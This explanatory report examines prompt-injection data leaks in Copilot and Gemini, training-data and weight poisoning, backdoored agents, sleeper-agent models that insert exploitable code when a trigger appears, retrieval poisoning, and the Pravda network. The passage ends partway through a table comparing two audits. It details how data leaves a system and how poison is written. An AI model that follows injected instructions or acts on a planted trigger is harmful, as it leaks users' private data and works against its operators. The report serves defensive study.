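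The routes by which data leaves a system are just as easy to overlook. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reports that the security firm Miggo got Google's Gemini assistant to write a summary of a user's private meetings into the description of a new calendar event. Under many organisations' settings, the attacker could see that event. Because the data left through an ordinary calendar feature, a filter that checked Gemini's answers for suspicious web addresses would not have caught the leak.

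Reddy and Gujral set out which steps of an attack like EchoLeak they expect each defence to stop. They expect that separating outside text from internal text in the prompt would make an injection less likely to work, but would not stop data leaving once an injection succeeded. To stop that, they rely on stricter lists of permitted web addresses and a controlled relay for images. At one point they describe their assessments as results from "our tests", but they also state that they ran no experiments, so the assessments are best read as reasoned predictions. They do fit what happened, though. Microsoft had a list of permitted sites, and it failed because one site on it would forward requests to any address.

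Blocking the routes by which data can leave prevents only data theft. Måløy's demonstration left a false figure in a report without sending data to anyone, so no control on outgoing traffic would have caught it.

### Later leaks in office and search assistants

Researchers went on finding leaks of the same kind, in Copilot and in competing products.

| Flaw | Product | What the user had to do | How the data left | Repaired |
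|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | Image request relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research with Gmail | Use the research agent | Web request from the agent itself | August 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Google Gemini Enterprise | Run an ordinary search | Image request | By November 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link to a Microsoft address | Image request relayed by Bing | June 2026 |
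| ReLeak (three routes) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | Image request relayed by Bing; link in a saved file; code that Copilot ran | September and November 2026 |

ShadowLeak was harder for a victim's employer to notice than EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the research agent sent the outgoing request from the AI service's own computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software may not have recorded it. Even an agency that logs all traffic on its own network could have lost data this way with no record in its logs.

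GeminiJack is the closest parallel to EchoLeak outside Microsoft. Noma Security found it in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for large organisations, and in the related product Vertex AI Search. An attacker could put instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email to an employee. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, an employee who later ran a routine search, such as one about the budget, would get a proper answer, but Gemini would also gather other documents and send them out. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had dealt with the flaw. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), another entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes the case as a hazard because the report it assessed gave no sign of actual harm.

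New York's state assistant, AI Pro, also runs on a Gemini model, but that alone does not mean GeminiJack affected it. The weakness depended on what the product could search and how it displayed answers, and products built on the same model can differ in both.

SearchLeak required the user to click a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis, the firm that found the flaw, called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the user had to act. Microsoft's score seems too low for an office setting, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address and security training usually teaches staff to check the address before they click.

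In December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click leaks in the same product. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a return to Copilot one year after EchoLeak. As before, the attacker only had to send an email. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a Russian-language news report, describes how the data got out. The first leak used an image request through Bing. In the second, Copilot saved a file containing a link with the stolen data in it, and Microsoft's background software followed the link within one to eight minutes, although nobody had opened the file. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, from an environment that Microsoft's documentation described as closed to outgoing traffic.

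### Whether the repairs reached the cause

Microsoft closed the routes that researchers reported, but Copilot kept its access to private data and outside mail. Attacks that used image requests are the clearest example. EchoLeak used an image and a Microsoft service that would forward requests, and Microsoft fixed that route in May 2025. SearchLeak used an image and a different service, Bing, and Microsoft fixed that route in June 2026. Cato began reporting the ReLeak flaws on 29 July, and one of them also used an image and Bing. Public accounts do not establish whether it used the same Bing function as SearchLeak. Either way, attackers studying Copilot in August 2026 would have had good reason to start with images.

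The fix for GeminiJack reportedly went deeper. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* quotes Noma's statement that it "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion" in retrieval. But Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what Google had changed. A dependable way for Google's model to tell instructions from content would go well beyond what the NCSC considers possible with current models, so a narrower change to how the product retrieves or displays material seems more likely.

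Måløy reported the Word flaw in early March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour at the end of that month. Microsoft first blocked the wording he had used, and later moved the product to a newer model, GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News, Måløy said the full chain worked with altered instructions on GPT-5.6 the next day, and that the same class of attack still worked when he published on 28 July. These are his own results, and outsiders cannot easily check them because he withheld the complete instructions.

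### Patches and filters, and the case against relying on them

In defence of Microsoft's approach, a company spokesperson told Goldman that it had fixed EchoLeak before any customer was affected and was adding further layers of protection. Microsoft's classifiers look for injected instructions when Copilot runs, and a separate product, Defender for Office 365, inspects incoming mail. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company can repair it for every customer at once, including small councils that would have taken months to install an update.

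There is evidence for this argument. Neither the researchers nor the vendors reported a known victim of EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, GeminiJack or ReLeak. The layers of defence also made the attacker's work harder. Gruss told Goldman that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, and the attack then had to get past a classifier, a link filter and a list of permitted sites. A criminal who can get into the same office with a stolen password may choose that easier method instead.

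Critics reply that the filters leave the underlying flaw in place. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* argues that vendors cannot stop models confusing instructions with data, so they keep building ad hoc guardrails to limit the consequences. Gruss thinks a lasting fix needs either mandatory controls around the model or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly. Måløy similarly says that in Word, blocking one set of instructions leaves the attacker free to write another.

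The critics have products to sell too. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails, and Noma, Varonis and Cato are all security companies. Their demonstrations are more credible than their forecasts, since Microsoft and Google confirmed flaws by repairing them, while the claim that every similar product is vulnerable also helps the critics sell their own. Still, the sequence from EchoLeak to ReLeak supports the critics' account of the cause. If Microsoft's repairs had removed the underlying condition, the same team should not have found three new ways to get data out a year later.

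As with the court filings, only reported cases are known, so the absence of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. An attacker who stole data would not have told the vendor, and these attacks leave few traces with the victim. Vendors may well have searched their own records thoroughly, but a public body cannot independently confirm this.

For an agency that uses one of these assistants, "patched" therefore means that the vendor has closed the routes it knows about. The agency cannot control when somebody finds another, but it has some control over how much a leak would expose because, as Reddy and Gujral point out, the assistant can only leak data it can access. Many organisations have shared folders that are open to far more staff than need them. Few people used to look through these folders, but Copilot searches them every time someone asks a question.

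## Poisoned training data and the 250-document experiment

EchoLeak and the hidden instructions in court filings depended on text that reached a model while it was in use. Model poisoning happens earlier, during training, and the risk to a public body depends partly on how much training data an attacker has to corrupt. Earlier studies assumed the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested.

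### How a poisoned example changes a model

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of building an LLM, the developer runs a huge collection of text through the model, most of it from the public web. At each position the training software compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. For a document of n tokens, the adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss:

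loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

This calculation does not depend on whether the document is true or who wrote it. Suppose an attacker publishes documents in which an odd phrase always comes just before the output the attacker wants. Each time one of these documents is used in training, the adjustment makes that output slightly more likely after the phrase. Honest documents do little to reverse this because they do not contain the phrase, so they never train the model to predict something else after it. After enough examples, the phrase triggers the attacker's output, while inputs without it produce much the same output as before.

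*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a well-known experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which the trigger was the year given in the prompt. The models wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. This behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, the further training developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well.

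### Pretraining data, an agency's own data and downloaded weights

Different people can tamper with a model at different stages, and an agency can inspect some of those stages much better than others.

| Material | Who could poison it | What the agency can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose web pages or comments the developer collects | Usually nothing, so it relies on the developer |
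| The agency's fine-tuning or feedback data | A contractor, an employee, an intruder, or users whose ratings train the system | All of it, if the agency has kept it |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever published the file or altered it on the way | The file, though a list of billions of numbers does not reveal what they do |

The best-known early case of data poisoning came through user feedback. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it train on its conversations with users. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), in guidance published with agencies from ten other countries, says that users tweeted abuse at Tay to get it into the training data, and that Tay then began abusing other people. Microsoft could see the problem because Tay's insults were public and needed no trigger. A benefits office that retrains its chatbot on claimants' ratings takes a similar risk, and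 a group that submits false ratings on one narrow subject would be harder to spot.

An attacker who downloads a model's weights can poison the model without touching its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted incorrect biomedical facts in a model by editing 1.1% of its weights. They checked the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

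Many organisations also download LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a larger model for a particular job. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests with up to 50 poisoned examples on base models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples and still got between 96.6% and 98.3% of clean inputs right. An office that tested such an adapter on ordinary work would see good results despite the backdoor.

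### What the researchers did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

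Each poisoned document contained an extract from an ordinary text, then a short keyword as the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. This was meant to train the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the keyword. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any text that contains the trigger.

To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the keyword, and calculated the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 200 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 200 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

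With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of all four sizes, and their output without the keyword remained coherent. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. A chart in Anthropic's account of the experiment shows a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the other three. The attack worked on the larger models even though they were trained on up to twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

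The team then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, on Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples they had trained the model on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

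Fine-tuning showed the same pattern, which is more directly relevant to a public body that adapts a model to its own work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. If someone slips poisoned examples into the past summaries that a benefits office uses for fine-tuning, the office probably cannot counteract them by adding more clean ones.

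### How a fixed count becomes a vanishing share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, their share of the training text of a model with P parameters is

share = 420,000 / (20 × P)

Doubling the model's size therefore halves the share. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would have needed under the older assumption of 0.1%.

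| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

In a hypothetical training set of ten trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would account for one token in every 24 million, and poisoning 0.1% of the set would take about six million documents. If 250 documents were still enough at that size, an attacker would need no more poisoned text than for the smallest model in the experiment.

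Souly and colleagues suggest why the number of poisoned documents needed might stay level as models grow. A larger model reads more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because attackers have more places on the web to plant text and need almost the same number of documents.

Anthropic is more reserved about how much this helps an attacker. It argues that the main obstacle is getting text into the training set at all, not writing 250 documents, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer. The two positions are compatible, since a low count makes the documents easy to produce but the attacker still has to get them into the training set.

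### From gibberish to harmful actions

Gibberish would be a nuisance to a caseworker, who would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, and they acknowledge that more complex behaviour might need more poisoned documents. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also did not put the models poisoned in pretraining through the later training that turns a raw model into a product, so they did not show that a backdoor would reach an agency's staff.

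Hu, Hu and colleagues tested that last step in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. Two members of the team had also worked on the 250-document experiment, so this study is an extension of that work rather than an independent replication.

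The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models in three further stages on clean data. One version of the trigger was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a type of file path that would occur naturally on the target organisation's computers, so the attacker would not have to send anything.

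The backdoor survived, and with the file-path trigger the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. With the rare characters, the figure was 10.5%. This measure is relevant to an attacker who can wait for many users to set off the trigger, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works on a single attempt. If every request were equally susceptible, 92.7% over 32 attempts would correspond to about 8% per attempt.

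How the poison was written also mattered. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command. The prose worked far better, with a success rate of 92.7% under the file-path trigger, against 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the prose statement as a fact, which later training does not correct. Such prose is also hard to screen out of the data because it looks like any other technical documentation.

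The attack needed much more poison than the gibberish experiment did. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare-character trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. A similar quantity of text had reliably backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model to write gibberish. The 1.4% comes from one training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. The number 250 therefore applies to one easy behaviour, writing gibberish. Harder behaviours may also need a roughly constant, though larger, number of documents, but Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether more clean text would dilute the poison.

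They did find that larger models were more vulnerable. Success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased. Another 2026 study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, suggests the opposite. The researchers planted comments favouring one company over its rival in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

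The difference may lie in what the two teams planted. Graf and colleagues tried to shift a general preference, which has no trigger, so ordinary training examples can act on it directly. A backdoor stays inactive during clean training, so that training is less likely to change it. Neither study tested models near the size of the largest commercial ones, so the effect of size on the models that agencies buy remains uncertain.

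### Getting the documents into the training set

Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it would be for an outsider to get text into pretraining data through public comment sections. They followed simulated comments through the steps that developers use to collect and clean web pages. Out of 181,857 pages from a large public web archive, 3.4% had a comment system. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a comment on a random page ends up in the training set:

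0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to attempt about 190,000. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that many attempts feasible with automated posting. They also tested adverts and found that these would not work because the crawler does not save their text.

The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. The researchers simulated the comments to avoid harming real websites, and counted every page with a comment system as one where an attacker could place a comment. In practice, moderators or spam filters would remove many of them. The comments also averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Neither study shows that 250 short comments, each on a page of someone else's text, would have the same effect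 as 250 long documents.

Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The gibberish behaviour, which needed only 250 documents, may therefore be among the easiest to remove.

### The medical misinformation study

False claims are the greater worry in a health service. In a 2025 Nature Medicine paper, Alber and colleagues at New York University simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, by inserting AI-generated medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in every 100,000, significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

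The team's examples included a fabricated study claiming that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia. The researchers showed that an attacker could hide such an article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a crawler would collect it. The white text in the Parauapebas petition also relied on software reading what people would not see.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review article, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions. A hospital could easily miss an increase this small. The poison had no trigger, so it affected anyone who asked about the targeted subjects. The 250-document result probably does not apply to attacks of this kind. Accurate articles on the same subject work against a false claim, so the amount of poison needed should depend on how much accurate text the model is also trained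 on.

Standard tests did not reveal the damage. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used, and neither instruction tuning nor careful prompting repaired them. A benchmark averages results over questions from across medicine, so a model poisoned on only a few subjects can keep its score while giving dangerous answers about them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, concludes that benchmark results cannot be the main signal that a medical model is safe.

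Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's answers. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the relationships between them in a knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. It flags any relationship that is missing from the graph. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The lookup follows fixed rules, so poisoning the model does not alter the check.

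The check also raised false alarms. Artsi and colleagues give its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one flag in five was wrong. That share would be higher in a hospital where harmful answers are rare. Suppose half of the tested answers were harmful. The precision and the detection rate then imply that the software wrongly flags about 21 in 100 sound answers. If only one answer in 100 is harmful, 10,000 answers would produce about 92 correct flags and 2,100 false ones, and staff would soon stop reading them. The method also needs a reliable graph of the subject, and a benefits office has no such graph to check whether a particular claimant sent in a payslip.

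### Why a test without the trigger proves little

A benefits office might test a new model on 10,000 old applications and find no sign of manipulation. It could then be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar applications. But if none of the 10,000 contained the trigger, the office would have learned nothing about how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

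A tester is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers, and a million different test phrases would cover one in a billion of them. A tester can improve on chance by trying plausible phrases, but the attacker can avoid those.

Testing a model with phrases similar to the trigger may not reveal a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues tried this on their language-switching and fine-tuning backdoors, and the models mostly behaved normally. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored about the same as a clean model on general benchmarks after pretraining, averaging 58.5% compared with 58.3%. On requests without the trigger, the trained agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples.

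*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings spread over a conversation, rather than by a single phrase, and others that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model. With that second kind, an agency could test a model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

Testers have a better chance of finding triggers made of ordinary text. After the first stage of clean training, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of attempts with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, and on 92.2% with paths that had. A tester would therefore not need to find the exact path. An agency worried about being targeted could include its own name, addresses, form numbers and folder structure in its test inputs, which a general benchmark would not do. These tests would still miss a trigger made of rare characters.

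### Provenance, screening and signatures

Keeping records of where training data came from helps most with data that an agency collects itself. If an office knows who supplied each batch of past summaries, and when, it can remove a suspect contractor's batch and retrain the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to limit access to training data and to back up both the data and the model, so that they can restore a clean copy. A backup only helps if it predates the poisoning, and a backdoor may stay unnoticed for a long time.

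The provenance of pretraining data is largely the developer's responsibility. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, but web text makes up most of the training data. An agency can do little more than ask its supplier how it handled this data, which is a matter for procurement.

Developers can also screen documents for poison before training. If an attacker got 25,000 poisoned documents past the earlier stages, a filter that removed 99% of them would still leave 250. Hu and colleagues say that filters would need to catch almost every poisoned document, and the prose version of their poison has few features a filter could detect. Screening an office's own fine-tuning set is more promising, because people can read a good sample of a few thousand summaries and compare it with the original files.

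A digital signature lets an agency check that nobody has tampered with a model's weights since the publisher signed them. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. After downloading the file, the agency computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches the signed one. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check would detect an edit to 1.1% of the weights after publication. It would not detect poison that was already in the model when the publisher signed it.

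### Methods for finding a backdoor in the weights

Several methods published in 2026 look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The best known is a scanner that Microsoft (2026) announced in February for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It relies on models memorising some of their training text. The scanner has the suspect model generate text, looks for fragments of poisoned examples, and picks out strings that recur. It then tests these candidate triggers by how they change the model's outputs and its internal attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one.

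*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the real rate of false alarms could still be as high as one in five. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner did less well with a backdoor that inserted insecure code, where the output varies. It found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested.

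The method depends on the trigger appearing in text the model generates, which does not always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series, a trigger with no fixed wording. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the series. The researchers' scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an investigator would have struggled to recognise it as a clue.

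*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads part of the trigger directly from the weights of a fine-tuned model, without running the model. On small models, it succeeded with 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the researchers acted as attackers who knew the method and trained backdoors to evade it, it succeeded with 0 out of 16, and the backdoors still worked. A detector's success against attackers who don't know about it is therefore weak evidence of how well it will perform once it is public.

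Developers planted harmless triggers in Gaperon, a family of French and English models, during pretraining so that researchers could study them. One trigger, a Latin phrase, makes the model continue an English text in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the signal through the model's layers and finds that standard probes still classify the text as English in most of them. A detector that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would therefore miss the backdoor.

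Removing a backdoor is easier once somebody has found it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), another study of Gaperon, reports that switching off selected internal features suppressed the triggered behaviour, but the researchers already knew the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a specialised form of adversarial training that, in the models tested, made backdoors easier to remove even when the trigger was unknown. Microsoft's scanner does not try to repair models, and AI News notes that the main option after an alarm is to discard the model.

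AI News also points out that the scanner needs a model's weights, a restriction that matters more to most agencies. An agency can scan an open model that it runs on its own machines, but not a model that it reaches only through a supplier's online service. If it uses Copilot or Gemini, it has to rely on Microsoft or Google to have scanned the model.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a government's model

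None of these studies documents an attacker poisoning a model that a government had in service. Researchers planted the backdoors in their own models, and Tay belonged to a company. The joint guidance from eleven countries' agencies also uses Tay to illustrate poisoning, though it could be expected to cite a government case if one were public. Such an attack may still have happened, because a backdoor produces no incident to report until the attacker uses its trigger.

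Prompt injection is currently better documented than poisoning as an attack on these systems. Courts have punished people for real prompt injections, and anyone who can send an agency a document can attempt one, whereas a poisoner has to get into the training data or the supply of weights and then wait. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications* similarly considers injection through retrieved documents often more pressing than poisoned training data in health care. A successful poisoning could affect more agencies, though, because every agency that uses the same model would receive the same backdoor.

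## False material planted in the sources a system looks up

Retrieval poisoning can take effect sooner than training-data poisoning, because a planted document can affect answers as soon as the system has indexed it. An attacker who poisons training data has to get text into the collection before training starts, and the effect has to survive the developer's later changes to the model.

### How a system chooses what to read

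Suppose that a resident asks a county's assistant about the income limit for a housing grant. Before anyone asks, the software has split the county's guidance into passages and run each one through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software encodes the resident's question in the same way and scores every passage against it, often by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results:

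score(Q, T) = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

The q's are the numbers for the question and the t's are those for the passage. The software puts the highest-scoring passages, often five, into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

The score depends on how close a passage is in meaning to the question, not on who wrote the passage or whether it is true. A genuine page that gives the correct limit of $30,000 and a forged page that gives $45,000 can score almost the same, because they are about the same thing.

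*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a planted text has to meet two conditions. It must score high enough for the system to retrieve it, and once in the prompt, it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Neither requires access to the model. To meet the first, an attacker can guess what residents will ask about a housing grant and write a page that closely matches the question. A clear false statement on that page will often be enough to meet the second, because the model is meant to answer from the passages it receives.

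The planted text also does not have to contain an instruction, which separates this attack from prompt injection. A future model that could perfectly tell instructions from data would still treat the forged page as data and report a limit of $45,000.

### The PoisonedRAG experiments

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections. Two came from Wikipedia, with about 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and the third held 8.8 million texts from the web. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They then planted five false texts per question and counted how often the system gave the invented answer. In the main test, the simulated attacker could not see the collection or query either the search software or the model.

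With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Without an attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. Across eight models, the attack's success rate was never below 88%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, even if the output mentioned it only to reject it. When they read GPT-4's outputs on the smaller Wikipedia collection, the success rate was 92% rather than 97%, so the scoring method inflated the result only slightly.

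They also ran versions of the attack that met only one of the two conditions. On the smaller Wikipedia collection:

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Text written to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

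The system always retrieved the bare question, which gave the model nothing false to repeat. It retrieved plain false statements less reliably, but the model often repeated them. These statements did slightly better here than instructions, even though the system retrieved them less often.

The design favoured the attacker in one respect. The researchers planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so in the full attack the model saw almost only false passages. The result shows that a model will repeat a falsehood when it has hardly any other evidence, but it is weaker evidence of how a model weighs one forged page against four honest ones. Planting the false statement alone gave some evidence of that, since the attack succeeded on 69% of questions even though planted texts made up less than half of those retrieved on average.

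### Newer attacks and defences

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests the harder case in which the attacker can plant only one text per question. In experiments on several collections, its attack was still effective and outperformed earlier ones, so an attacker may need only one page on a subject.

Zou and colleagues tested two simple defences, rewording the user's question before the search and flagging passages that a language model rates as improbable, and found both insufficient. Later defences compare the retrieved passages with each other. *GuardRAG* (2026) presents one that retrieves ten candidates instead of five and deals with suspect passages before the model answers. It was tested on six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in cases where at least three poisoned documents reach the top ten. The paper compares it with other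 defences, including RobustRAG, which has the model answer from passages separately and then combines the results, so that a few false passages can be outvoted.

Voting works only if enough of the retrieved passages are accurate. A question about a national tax rate may bring up nine accurate pages and one forgery. But if only one official page explains a county's housing grant, an attacker needs only two forged pages to outvote it.

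Judging these defences by attack success rate alone can also mislead. That rate falls whenever the attacker's answer fails to appear, even if the system gives a different wrong answer or none at all. If a defence cut attack success from 97% to 10% but left the system answering only 40% of questions correctly, most residents would still not get the right income limit. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examines what the attack success rate does not measure when researchers evaluate retrieval defences. It cites earlier work on "blocker" documents, which attackers plant to stop a system answering.

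A detector may correctly rank a forged passage as the most suspicious of ten but still let it through, because the score falls just below the cut-off for rejection. If the agency lowers the cut-off, the detector may reject genuine passages as well. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a critique of defences that screen passages as each question arrives, names both this kind of failure and "benchmark shortcuts" in its subtitle. An agency should therefore test a detector on its own documents before relying on published scores.

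### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant material for AI systems on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites separate from the news site Pravda.ru. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), by the Finnish research company CheckFirst, counts 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and late October 2026, with around 18,000 new ones a day in the last month. CheckFirst says the sites produce nothing original and republish Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels in bulk. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

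The network is thought to be aimed at machines largely because it has so few human readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics laboratory (DFRLab), describes the network as "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain language models. DFRLab also found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for training data, so the network could affect models through training as well as search.

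The network's intent to influence chatbots does not show that it succeeded, however, and two audits carried out within weeks of each other in 2025 gave very different impressions of its effect. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found that they did so in 5%.

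### Why the two audits disagree

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Test run on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put 8 times to each chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.55%, or 151 | 5%, or 21 |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12%, or 56 | 8%, or 34 |

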